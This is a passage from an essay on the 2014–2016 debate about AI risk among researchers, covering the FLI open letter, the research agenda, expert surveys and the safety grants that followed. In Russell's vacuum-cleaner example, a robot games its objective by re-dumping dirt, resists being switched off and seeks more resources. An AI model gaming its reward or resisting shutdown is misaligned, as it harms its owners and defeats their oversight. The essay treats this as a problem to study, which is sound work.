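| Economic effects | Median wages fall behind output per person | Policies that spread the gains |

The third row of the list covers superintelligence without naming it. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that many stories of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice, because in all of them people fail to tell the machine properly what to do. They found the stories less frightening for that reason, since the problem was old and engineers were working on it. The forum critic drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that the proposed solutions, common sense and reliable self-monitoring, were far beyond the AI of 2015, and that the two men hadn't considered whether superintelligence would make the problem fundamentally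 harder.

They argued, as neither the celebrities nor most of the sceptics had, that a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks" if somebody put it in charge of weapons, financial markets or machines that synthesise biological molecules. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to work on control now, even if they disagree with Bostrom.

Dietterich welcomed the attention that the warnings brought, which he called "long-overdue", and Musk's $10 million for safety research (Stauth, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, March 2015). But he expected more ordinary problems than the warnings described. He said that computers can beat people at chess but can still make a wrong move.

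### Bengio

Bengio was harsher about the alarm than Dietterich. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) mentions that the alarm might put off investors and students, then reports Bengio's fear for his colleagues' safety. He said that "crazy people" might believe AI was an extreme danger to humanity and "might take people like us as targets".

Bengio gave a fuller account of his views to Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*. He said that some people were "grossly overestimating" recent progress and that he had sometimes thought the field should be called artificial stupidity. When Knight asked about machines that improve themselves, Bengio replied that machine learning systems do improve, but very slowly, from millions of examples, and only at specialised tasks. He said the algorithms were nothing like "little virus things that are self-programming".

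But when Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio said, "Absolutely." He was more worried about bad uses of AI than about machines taking over, and mentioned weapons, advertising that manipulates people and the loss of jobs. He wanted society to decide together how to respond.

Nearly everything Bengio said against the alarm was about the AI of the time, which Bostrom hadn't claimed was dangerous. His comments about the future have held up less well. He suggested testing whether a machine understands language by having it read a paragraph and seeing if it could answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would. "We are still far from that," he said in January 2016. Within seven years chatbots could do it with most ordinary paragraphs, and Bengio later changed his mind about the danger.

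### Rutherford's moonshine

Russell's best-known early defence of the warnings was a reply to a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier recorded the long talk, *The Myth Of AI*, for Edge in November 2014 after reading what Musk and Hawking had said. Lanier (2014) admired the algorithms but thought the mythology around them resembled a religion, with an all-powerful being and an end of days. He said this mythology caused AI winters and hid the people behind the technology, such as the translators whose unpaid work made machine translation possible.

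Lanier then imagined cheap 3-D-printed drones that fly around killing people. He thought it wouldn't matter whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI had sent them, because the harm comes from the drone. In his view, a society that worries about the algorithm is avoiding the harder political problem of controlling the hardware.

Edge published replies from other contributors, including Brooks, who suggested that dangerous AI might be centuries away. Russell answered with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell wrote that an expert may call something impossible only hours before a discovery makes it possible.

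The story shows that a great expert's confident denial can be weak evidence. It doesn't show that superintelligence is near, and Russell admitted that it didn't prove AI would end the world. He thought it would be enough to argue convincingly that the chance was more than infinitesimal. He had also picked a striking case, since experts have correctly called many other things impossible and those predictions are rarely retold.

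Szilard's idea was also a long way from a bomb. He did not show that uranium could release the neutrons needed for a chain reaction until 3 March 1939, five and a half years after he had the idea. If AI followed the same course, the key idea would come without warning, but people would then have several years before the machine was built. Russell could reply that a few years isn't long if the control problem takes decades to solve.

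Russell's answer to Lanier's argument about drones is stronger. A capable system on the internet would have access to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure, so it wouldn't need drones to do harm. In his lecture slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell points out that humans affect the world with words. Lanier's proposal to control the hardware would therefore have to include controlling what people do when a machine persuades them.

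Russell agreed with the sceptics about some of the warnings. He wrote on Edge that many arguments for the danger were unconvincing, especially those that relied on faster computer chips or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. In the slides he noted that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was imminent. He and Allan Dafoe later made the same point to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, and objected that warning of a long-term risk does not mean claiming it is imminent.

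### A vacuum cleaner with the wrong objective

*AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Russell's complaint, from his website, that the field had worked for over 50 years on the assumption "the more intelligent, the better". His argument against that assumption doesn't require a sudden breakthrough, and a robot vacuum cleaner from the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig is enough to explain it. The numbers here are made up.

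AI researchers try to build machines that make good decisions, and they judge a decision by how well it meets an objective that people have supplied. Suppose a robot's owner wants a clean floor and tells the robot to collect as much dirt as possible. The robot scores one point per gram. The room contains 100 grams of dirt, which the robot needs 20 minutes to collect, and the robot will run for two hours. It can also empty its container almost instantly.

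The objective is slightly wrong because the owner cares about the floor, not the dirt collected. Such mistakes are very common. Russell and colleagues point out that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but they can't prove that the specification is what people want, because nobody has formally defined what people want.

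A simple robot never exposes the mistake in the objective, because it cleans the room once, scores 100 and stops. A cleverer robot works out that it can tip the dirt back onto the carpet and collect it again. It cleans the room six times and scores 600, leaving the floor dirty for most of the two hours. Both robots have the same objective, but the owner is worse off with the cleverer one.

After 40 minutes the robot has 200 points and is on track to earn another 400, which it would lose if its owner switched it off. A real vacuum cleaner can't prevent this, but a machine that understood people and switches could, and its objective would favor any action that kept it running and lost it fewer than 400 points. The objective would also favor getting more dirt, more time and a second robot. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and Russell made it part of his own argument.

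The owner can fix the objective by rewarding a clean floor instead. That stops the robot from tipping out the dirt, but a very capable robot might then lock the door, since people bring dirt in on their shoes. Each fix addresses only the failures somebody has noticed. A vacuum cleaner's failures are a nuisance, and the owner can keep trying. Russell feared that a far more capable system could do something irreversible before anyone corrected its objective.

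The early steps are hard to dispute, and Dietterich and Horvitz made the same point with their example of a speeding car. The later steps hold only if the machine pursues its objective single-mindedly and understands the world well enough to defend itself. Engineers might never build such a machine, or might design it to stop and ask, as Dietterich and Horvitz recommended. Russell's own solution, a machine that learns people's values from their behaviour, was similar. He admitted that behaviour is poor evidence of what people value, because they are irrational and weak-willed and disagree with one another. But there is a huge amount of this evidence, and companies would need to solve the problem anyway before they could sell a robot that is safe in a kitchen.

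These researchers disagreed mainly about how much the field had to change. Dietterich and Horvitz listed the problem among several engineering challenges. Russell thought researchers should stop pursuing pure intelligence and aim for intelligence provably aligned with human values. He compared this to nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containing the reaction as part of their work rather than as a branch of ethics.

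### The open letter of January 2015

On 2 January 2015, FLI brought about 70 researchers together at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and kept reporters out so that people could speak freely. Nine days later, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced the resulting letter, which had just over 70 signatures. (FLI's website now dates the letter to 28 October 2015, which can't be right.) The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time AAAI's magazine printed it that winter.

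The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mild. It begins with the successes of AI, such as speech recognition and machine translation, and says that the end of disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". Its only hint of danger is a phrase about "avoiding potential pitfalls", and it doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. It asks for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which it explains as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That is a fair summary of the control problem, but the same requirement applies to simpler technology, such as a car's brakes.

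The accompanying research agenda, which Russell wrote with Daniel Dewey of Oxford and Tegmark, does. Most of it concerns economics, law and the reliability of ordinary software. It divides the technical work into four parts:

- Verification asks whether engineers built the system right.
- Validity asks whether they built the right system, and this is where the vacuum cleaner comes in.
- Security is about keeping attackers out.
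- Control asks whether people can still fix the system if they built it wrong.

The agenda then revisits all four for machines that might surpass people at most mental tasks. One problem is how to verify a machine that keeps rewriting itself. Results in logic going back to Kurt Gödel suggest that such a machine can't straightforwardly prove its successors trustworthy. Another problem is how to design a machine that doesn't resist when people switch it off or give it a new purpose.

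Russell and colleagues didn't say how likely superintelligent machines were. They compared research on the risks to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house probably won't burn down. They cited Bostrom's book several times but also quoted the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

### Who signed, and what the headlines did

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), in the version published in the AAAI's magazine, lists the earliest signatories in the order they signed. Russell signed first, then Dietterich and Horvitz. Among machine learning researchers, LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the three leading figures in deep learning, signed. So did Ilya Sutskever of Google, Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, and Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, who founded the field's main journal.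 George, Phoenix and Etzioni, who all publicly made light of the danger, were among the first fifteen. Ng, Jordan and Brooks are not among these early signatories, though any of them may have signed later.

DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were listed sixth, seventh and eighth among the open letter's signatories, and Hassabis also commented on the research agenda. Two months earlier Musk had written that the leading AI companies saw the danger and believed they could control it. The founders' signatures are consistent with that claim but don't confirm it. By signing, the founders agreed that safety research was important and timely, but LeCun agreed with that too and thought Musk was exaggerating, so the signatures don't show how likely the founders thought a catastrophe was.

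Musk was 37th on the list, Bostrom 45th and Hawking 46th, but the press gave the celebrities much more prominence. Despite its calm headline, CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". TweakTown said FLI wanted researchers to sign a letter "to protect humans from intelligent machines". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused CNET and the BBC of doing worse. It explained that such stories came about when a reporter in a hurry read a dull letter, saw Musk's and Hawking's names on it, and filled the story with their old quotations instead of phoning any of the researchers who had written it.

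Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI and one of the people behind the letter, told Popular Science she was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence. Bart Selman of Cornell, who was also behind the letter and had co-chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz, told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm people down. He considered superintelligence a question for "a few people" to work on, and "not that big of a worry for us".

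The reporters' accounts had some basis, however. FLI existed to reduce risks to humanity's survival, and the agenda discussed an intelligence explosion. Within days Musk gave FLI his $10 million and talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The Popular Science writer had to add a note admitting that he had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. Even some who had signed the letter remembered it as bolder than it was. Cecilia Tilli, an Oxford researcher, wrote in Slate that it described the foremost goal of AI research as building systems that perform "at (or above) human level", though the letter contains no mention of human level.

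### Whether signing meant agreeing with Bostrom

The table compares the letter and the agenda with what Bostrom believed.

| Claim | Open letter | Research agenda | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on safe AI is worth doing now | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machines may surpass people at most mental tasks | Not mentioned | Few would confidently call the chance negligible | Somewhat likely this century |
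| An intelligence explosion may follow | Not mentioned | Worth studying, though many experts doubt it | A serious possibility |
| Catastrophe is then a plausible default | Not mentioned | Not claimed | Yes |

Those who signed were agreeing only with the top row. Horvitz signed, and by the end of the month he had said he fundamentally didn't expect a loss of control. Dietterich signed and called the fear of extermination more science fiction than fact. Bostrom signed too, so a signature doesn't show whether a researcher agreed with him or with Horvitz. Reporters were therefore wrong to count the signatures as support for Musk, and the signatures aren't evidence that the field accepted *Superintelligence* either.

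The signatures do count against one of the sceptics' arguments. Ng's comparison with Mars depended on the claim that nobody could yet do productive work on the remote danger, but the letter ends by saying that "there are concrete research directions that can be pursued today". A signatory could accept Ng's claim and have only the near-term research in mind. However, the agenda's proposals for very capable machines include inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do, and the agenda cites an early paper on it that Russell and Ng published in 2000.

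## What surveys show about researchers' opinions

Both sides claimed to speak for the experts. Sofge, replying to Gates in Popular Science, wrote that "genuine A.I. researchers" were "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". He relied on answers from four people, and said he hadn't chosen them for their published opinions. In May 2015 Ramez Naam, who had briefed Gates on search technology while at Microsoft, asked on Marginal Revolution what "actual AI researchers" thought. He quoted Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng, all sceptics, and took LeCun's words from Sofge's interview.

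The blogger Scott Alexander complained that articles like these kept quoting the same few people. That month he published a list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which included Russell and DeepMind's Shane Legg. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, quotes his criteria. He included only full professors "at good schools with lots of highly-cited papers" and well-respected scientists at big companies. They had to work in AI and machine learning, and to have spoken out firmly more than once about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk". Because of the "and/or", the list included people who weren't worried, such as Moravec, who expected machines to overtake people by 2050 and welcomed it.

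Sofge showed that some good researchers were calm and Alexander showed that others were worried, but neither showed how many held each view. Roughly 1,600 people published at the two main machine learning conferences in 2015. Just 5% of them would be 80 people, enough for a list like Alexander's or a magazine article like Sofge's. Both pieces could therefore have appeared whether 5% or 95% of researchers were worried.

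Krakovna concluded from Alexander's article that "AI researchers agree that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". That may well be true of the people Alexander quoted, but he had chosen them, and they were prominent and outspoken. A writer at Econlib found the rival lists of experts worrying, because in economics long lists on both sides mean that nobody knows who is right. The lists can't show that either, since a large field can supply a long list for an opinion that few of its members hold. Finding out what researchers as a whole believed required asking many of them the same question.

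### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey that they ran from November 2012 into 2013, before any of the celebrity warnings. The dates for human-level machines in Bostrom's book come from this survey.

Respondents estimated when there would be a "high-level machine intelligence", meaning one that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Assuming that it would exist one day, they then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the median date by which respondents saw an even chance of such a machine, and the average probability they gave to the two bad outcomes.

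| Group | Replies | Even chance by | On balance bad | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
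| **All** | **170 of 549** | **2040** | **13%** | **18%** |

Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts gave a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That figure is for all the groups combined, and two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of the two men had organised or hosted. Those at the general intelligence conferences were committed to returning AI to the goal of general intelligence, and they were also the most afraid of catastrophe. The most cited authors put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 21%.

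Muehlhauser agreed with Bostrom about the danger, but in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* he used the fairer figures, reporting only the answers of the most cited authors. On average, they gave an "on balance good" outcome a 40% chance, the highest of any outcome, and existential catastrophe "just 8%". He also thought their predicted dates deserved little weight, because people who build practical AI systems are not experts in long-term forecasting.

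Even the 8% average is sensitive to individual answers, because only 29 people answered. If one of them had answered 100% instead of 0%, the average would have been more than three percentage points higher.

The invitation may also have put off sceptics. In it, Müller and Bostrom told the most cited authors that Bostrom would use the results in a forthcoming book called *Superintelligence*. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 conference, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To see whether others who hadn't answered shared his view, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 of them at random and pressed them by email, and three then responded. The two from the most cited group expected human-level machines earlier than their colleagues did, but Müller and Bostrom admit that so few answers are not conclusive.

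Researchers had disagreed about this for decades. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll that Donald Michie took of 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial. The organisers of a 2006 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of AI asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said never and another 41% said in more than 50 years. They were much more sceptical than any of the four groups in the table, which shows how much the results depend on who is asked.

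### Machine learning researchers in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed a group much closer to the researchers this dispute was about. They wrote to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted replied (21%). Half of the respondents had been in the field for six years or less, so most were too young to remember an AI winter.

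Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom, requiring machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Collectively, respondents gave a 10% chance of such machines arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Ng's "hundreds of years" was therefore late compared with his field's forecast, though possibly only a minority of researchers would have found it absurd.

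The machine learning researchers surveyed gave median probabilities of 20% to an "extremely good" outcome for humanity, 25% to a "good" one, 10% to a "bad" one and 5% to an "extremely bad" one "(e.g., human extinction)". A year earlier, when Soares argued with Atkinson in Washington, he had used 5% only as a hypothetical answer to a very similar question. The researchers had stronger doubts about an intelligence explosion, Bostrom's route to disaster. Half thought the argument for it was probably wrong, and 29% thought the argument was probably right.

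Grace and colleagues also showed people an excerpt from Russell's reply to Lanier on Edge, and asked whether it pointed to an important problem.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% |
| Not an important problem | 19% |
| A moderately important problem | 31% |
| An important problem | 34% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 5% |

Seventy percent of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important. But when Grace and colleagues asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in the field, 63% said less valuable or much less valuable, and about 8% said more. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% must have held both views. The typical machine learning researcher seems to have agreed with Russell that the problem was real, but leaned towards Ng's view on whether to work on it yet.

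Researchers' views of how hard the problem is may help to explain this. About a quarter thought it easier than other problems in the field, 42% thought it about as hard, and a third thought it harder. Someone who expects a problem of ordinary difficulty has little reason to start work on it decades early, but Bostrom and Russell expected this one to be exceptionally hard.

Nearly half of the respondents (48%) wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and only 12% wanted a lower one. This is compatible with the 63% figure. Safety research here meant work on minimising the risks of AI in general, so Dietterich could have supported more of it while calling doomsday scenarios science fiction. Some of the 63% who thought the problem less valuable than most could also have thought it was getting too little attention.

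Opinions varied by region far more than press coverage suggested. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it to take 74. A reporter who interviewed only American-trained researchers would have heard later forecasts than those of the field as a whole.

### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni ran his own poll in March 2016. The details come from *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a record kept by AI Impacts, a research group Grace belongs to. The AAAI sent a single question to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to AI, and 80 (41%) replied. The question included Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and read, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

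In Etzioni's survey, no respondents expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never arrive. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who also worked on the Grace survey, and Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. They added that Bostrom had asked about the threat, and that more than half of the most cited researchers in his survey had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more.

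Dafoe and Russell were right to criticize Etzioni's inference, but their own figure favors their side because it combines "on balance bad", which might mean mass unemployment, with the end of humanity. They also joked that Etzioni could have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. The poll doesn't show that either, because it had no option for fellows who thought superintelligence was likely but uncertain.

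Dafoe and Russell said Etzioni's poll was entirely consistent with Bostrom's results, and the Future of Humanity Institute reports that a longer analysis by them found the two surveys similar. Bostrom directed the institute and Dafoe was a research associate there, but their claim about dates is easy to check. In 2016, "more than 25 years" meant after 2041. The most cited authors had given even odds of human-level machines only by 2050, with superintelligence to follow, so most of them would have chosen that answer too. The "never" answers are harder to reconcile. A quarter of the fellows Etzioni polled ruled out superintelligence, whereas only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said there would never be an even chance of human-level machines. The questions differ, but some of that gap probably reflects real scepticism among senior researchers.

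In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still thought that claims about the risk of AI should be settled with data.

### The same answers reported two ways

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence will arrive within 25 years, an 80% chance that it will arrive later, and a 10% chance that it never will. On Etzioni's form she ticks "more than 25 years". Suppose she also thinks that, if it arrives, there is an 8% chance of catastrophe. Her overall chance of catastrophe is then

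(0.10 + 0.80) × 0.08 = 7.2%,

or about one in 14. Nearly all of that comes from the years Etzioni considered unforeseeable. He would count her as someone who sees no threat, and Russell would count her as an ally, and she has not changed her mind about anything.

Anyone with a deadline could do the same with the real results.

| Survey | "Researchers aren't worried" | "Researchers are worried" |
|---|---|---|
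| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors | They gave good outcomes a 60% chance and catastrophe 8% | They gave bad outcomes, including catastrophe, a 21% chance |
| Grace and colleagues | 63% thought Russell's problem less valuable to work on now than others | 70% thought it at least moderately important |
| Etzioni | 92.5% put superintelligence more than 25 years away or said never | 75% expected it eventually |

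Every cell in the table is accurate, but the word "worried" is misleading because it combines how likely a disaster is, how soon it might come and whether anyone should act on it now. Researchers in 2016 mostly thought that a disaster was possible but unlikely, that it was decades away, and that working on the problem was not the best use of their own time.

### Who didn't answer, and how much the wording matters

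Most of the people contacted for each of the three surveys didn't reply. If worried people were more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried the field was.

Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying respondents, keeping the survey to 12 minutes and leaving its subject out of the invitation. They also looked up public information about the people who replied and a random sample of those who didn't. Those who replied had been in the field for 8.6 years on average, against 11.1 for the others, and had about 40% fewer citations, so eminent researchers were underrepresented. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, which slightly understates them. Among respondents, neither seniority nor citations predicted when people expected human-level machines, but the published test covers only dates, so eminent researchers might still have differed about the danger.

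If the answers about an "extremely bad" outcome were typical of all 352 respondents, about half of them, or 176 people, would have given it a chance of 5% or more. Even if all 1,282 people who didn't reply thought the chance was zero, those 176 would be 11% of the researchers contacted. The survey therefore refutes the idea that no genuine researchers saw a risk, though it can't prove that half the field put the risk at 5% or more.

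In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the method with evidence from a larger 2023 repeat of the survey, answered by 2,778 researchers (15% of those she contacted). About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so hardly anyone quit over the questions about extinction. She also looked separately at people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of power, was 5%, the same as for everyone, so the result was not produced by people who cared deeply about the danger.

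That is a good answer to the charge of bias, but if people who have barely considered a question give the same number as people who have, the number may not reflect much thought. Someone who believes a disaster is very unlikely but doesn't want to say "impossible" might well write 5% and perhaps mean one in 10,000. Grace lists this objection herself.

The answers about dates are less reliable, because they depended so much on wording that either side could have got the timeline it wanted with a different question. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the dates should be about the same. But respondents gave the first a 50% chance of happening within 45 years, and the second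 a 50% chance within 122 years. The answers also changed depending on whether respondents gave the year in which an event would reach a given probability or its probability by a given year.

The people who ran the surveys had opinions too. FLI and the Future of Humanity Institute helped pay for the 2016 survey, and Grace and colleagues thank Bostrom for inspiring it. Etzioni was a public critic of Bostrom. The best protection against bias is to publish the questions and all the answers, as Grace and colleagues did, including the 63% result that was unfavorable to Russell's view.

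### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

Later surveys have had far more respondents, but not higher response rates. AI Impacts mentions a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 50% larger than its own 2023 survey but had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts collected responses for its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report on those results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 of 19,874 invitations (10%) brought a reply, and 1,580 of the replies were usable.

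Respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power had risen to 10%, from 5% the year before, and the average was 18%. Across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or higher. Respondents had also changed the date by which they gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task.

| Year of survey | Even chance by |
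|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The wording of the question still greatly affected the answers. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be automated, the forecast was 2098. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

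Two other sources from 2026 show what happens when respondents select themselves or someone else selects them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event nearly the same question.

Before the speakers began, the audience's average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The people who came presumably already cared about the subject.

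SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes what is in effect a new version of Alexander's list. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed 22 interviews with current and former employees of AI companies and has released 12. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that it used its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

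In the newest poll, the website Cybernews questioned only 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half (48.5%) expected AI to have a good effect in the long run, 19.4% expected a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The 9.7% is the share of respondents who expected the worst, about ten people. It isn't directly comparable to the 8% from Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors, which is the average chance that people gave to the worst, including those who expected things to go well.

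*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which almost four in ten of these researchers wanted companies to slow development of the most advanced systems, and more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Nobody asked machine learning researchers that question in 2016, when even Soares denied wanting to stop anything.

The recent surveys are weak evidence of what researchers thought in 2015, because most of the people surveyed are different. AI Impacts sent its latest invitations to nearly 20,000 addresses, and the 1,634 authors from the 2016 survey would make up only 8% of those even if all of them were included. The newcomers had also seen ChatGPT before they answered, so a rise from 5% to 10% can't show that researchers had been more worried all along than they said.

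The repeat surveys make the 2016 result harder to dismiss as a fluke. In 2023 Grace asked about "extremely bad" outcomes again, with a much larger sample drawn from six publications and conferences instead of two, and the median was still 5%. Over the same seven years, the even-odds date moved 14 years closer. Researchers' estimates of the danger changed less than their estimates of when it might arrive, which weakens any case for calm that relied on the dates.

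No survey measured how researchers reacted to the celebrity warnings. Müller and Bostrom finished theirs before Musk and Hawking spoke, and Grace and colleagues began theirs after Gates had. The two surveys questioned different people and defined machine intelligence differently, and one reported an average while the other reported a median. The difference between the 8% of 2013 and the 5% of 2016 therefore doesn't show that the warnings had any effect on researchers.

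## The money, meetings and research that followed

Researchers' actions after the celebrity warnings are well documented, though no survey measured how the warnings changed their opinions. By the summer of 2016, machine learning had a grant programme for AI safety, a safety symposium at one of its main conferences, a new laboratory that promised to build AI for everyone's benefit, and a practical list of safety problems. Musk paid for some of this, but much of the rest came from people who had worried about AI before he spoke or who thought he was exaggerating.

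### Musk's $10 million

Musk announced his gift to FLI on 15 January 2015, a few days after the open letter came out. He had attended the Puerto Rico conference that led to the letter (CSER, 2015). "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). He had been warning about AI since June 2014, so the researchers can't have given him the idea, but FLI says their signatures moved him to donate. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had paid for the conference.

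FLI then invited researchers to apply for $6 million of the money, which it had to spend evenly over three years. Nearly 300 applied, asking for a total of $105 million. The charitable foundation Open Philanthropy had followed the process closely and thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover, so it added $1,186,000, as it explains in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). On 1 July FLI announced 37 grants worth about $7 million in all, so roughly one applicant in eight succeeded.

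The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the grants. By far the largest, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a policy research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge. Thirty-two grants funded research projects and averaged about $149,000. The other four paid for conferences and teaching.

About half the money went to established researchers in AI and computer science. The two largest project grants went to Russell, who received $342,727, and Francesca Rossi, president of the main international AI conference, who received $275,000. Both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, though Open Philanthropy thought the review panel had judged proposals on their quality. Percy Liang, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, received $255,160. Dietterich and Veloso received $200,000 each, although Dietterich had compared the doomsday scenarios to science fiction and Veloso thought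 people exaggerated the danger. None of the three leading figures in deep learning led a funded project, and only one of the 37 project titles mentions a deep network.

Dietterich's project was about situations that a system's designers never thought of. Suppose a robot can take a short route worth 10 points, with a 1% chance of an accident that costs 100, or a safe route worth 6. The short route scores

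0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9

on average, so a machine that maximises its average score will choose it. Dietterich wanted a machine that rules out unsafe actions first and only then looks for the highest score. The harder part is that nobody may have told the robot about the 1%. It therefore has to notice that its surroundings are unfamiliar, act cautiously and ask a person for help.

Russell had admitted in his own proposal that people's behaviour is poor evidence of what they value, and Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 to work on this problem. If a woman drives home by a slow route, a program built on the assumption that people always choose well will infer that she likes that route, though she may not know a faster one. Evans wanted algorithms that allow for mistakes, procrastination and impulse when they infer what a person wants.

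Paul Christiano, at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study a machine that does what its operator would have done if asked. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists two obstacles he planned to work on. The machine might predict the operator wrongly, and some matters might be too complicated for the operator to judge unaided.

All three projects could have helped with an ordinary robot. Only two of the 37 project titles contain "superintelligence", and neither project's leader worked in a university computing department. One leader was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received $250,000, partly to build simple models of a machine that has no incentive to resist when programmers correct its goals.

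Without Musk, a programme of this size probably would not have existed in 2015. Open Philanthropy called it the first set of grants explicitly meant to pay mainstream academics for AI safety research. But other funding was coming. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority by March 2015, and in December the Leverhulme grant, which was larger than Musk's gift, went to a new centre in Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015).

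### The symposium at NIPS

The idea of discussing the warnings at NIPS came from a conversation at the conference banquet in December 2014, less than two months after Musk talked about summoning the demon. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher who was there, describes the conversation in *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016). He writes that the people behind the recent advances thought it ridiculous that their "faltering steps" were anywhere near a demon. Those at the table had different worries about the effect on their research, but they agreed to join the debate because otherwise somebody else would speak for them.

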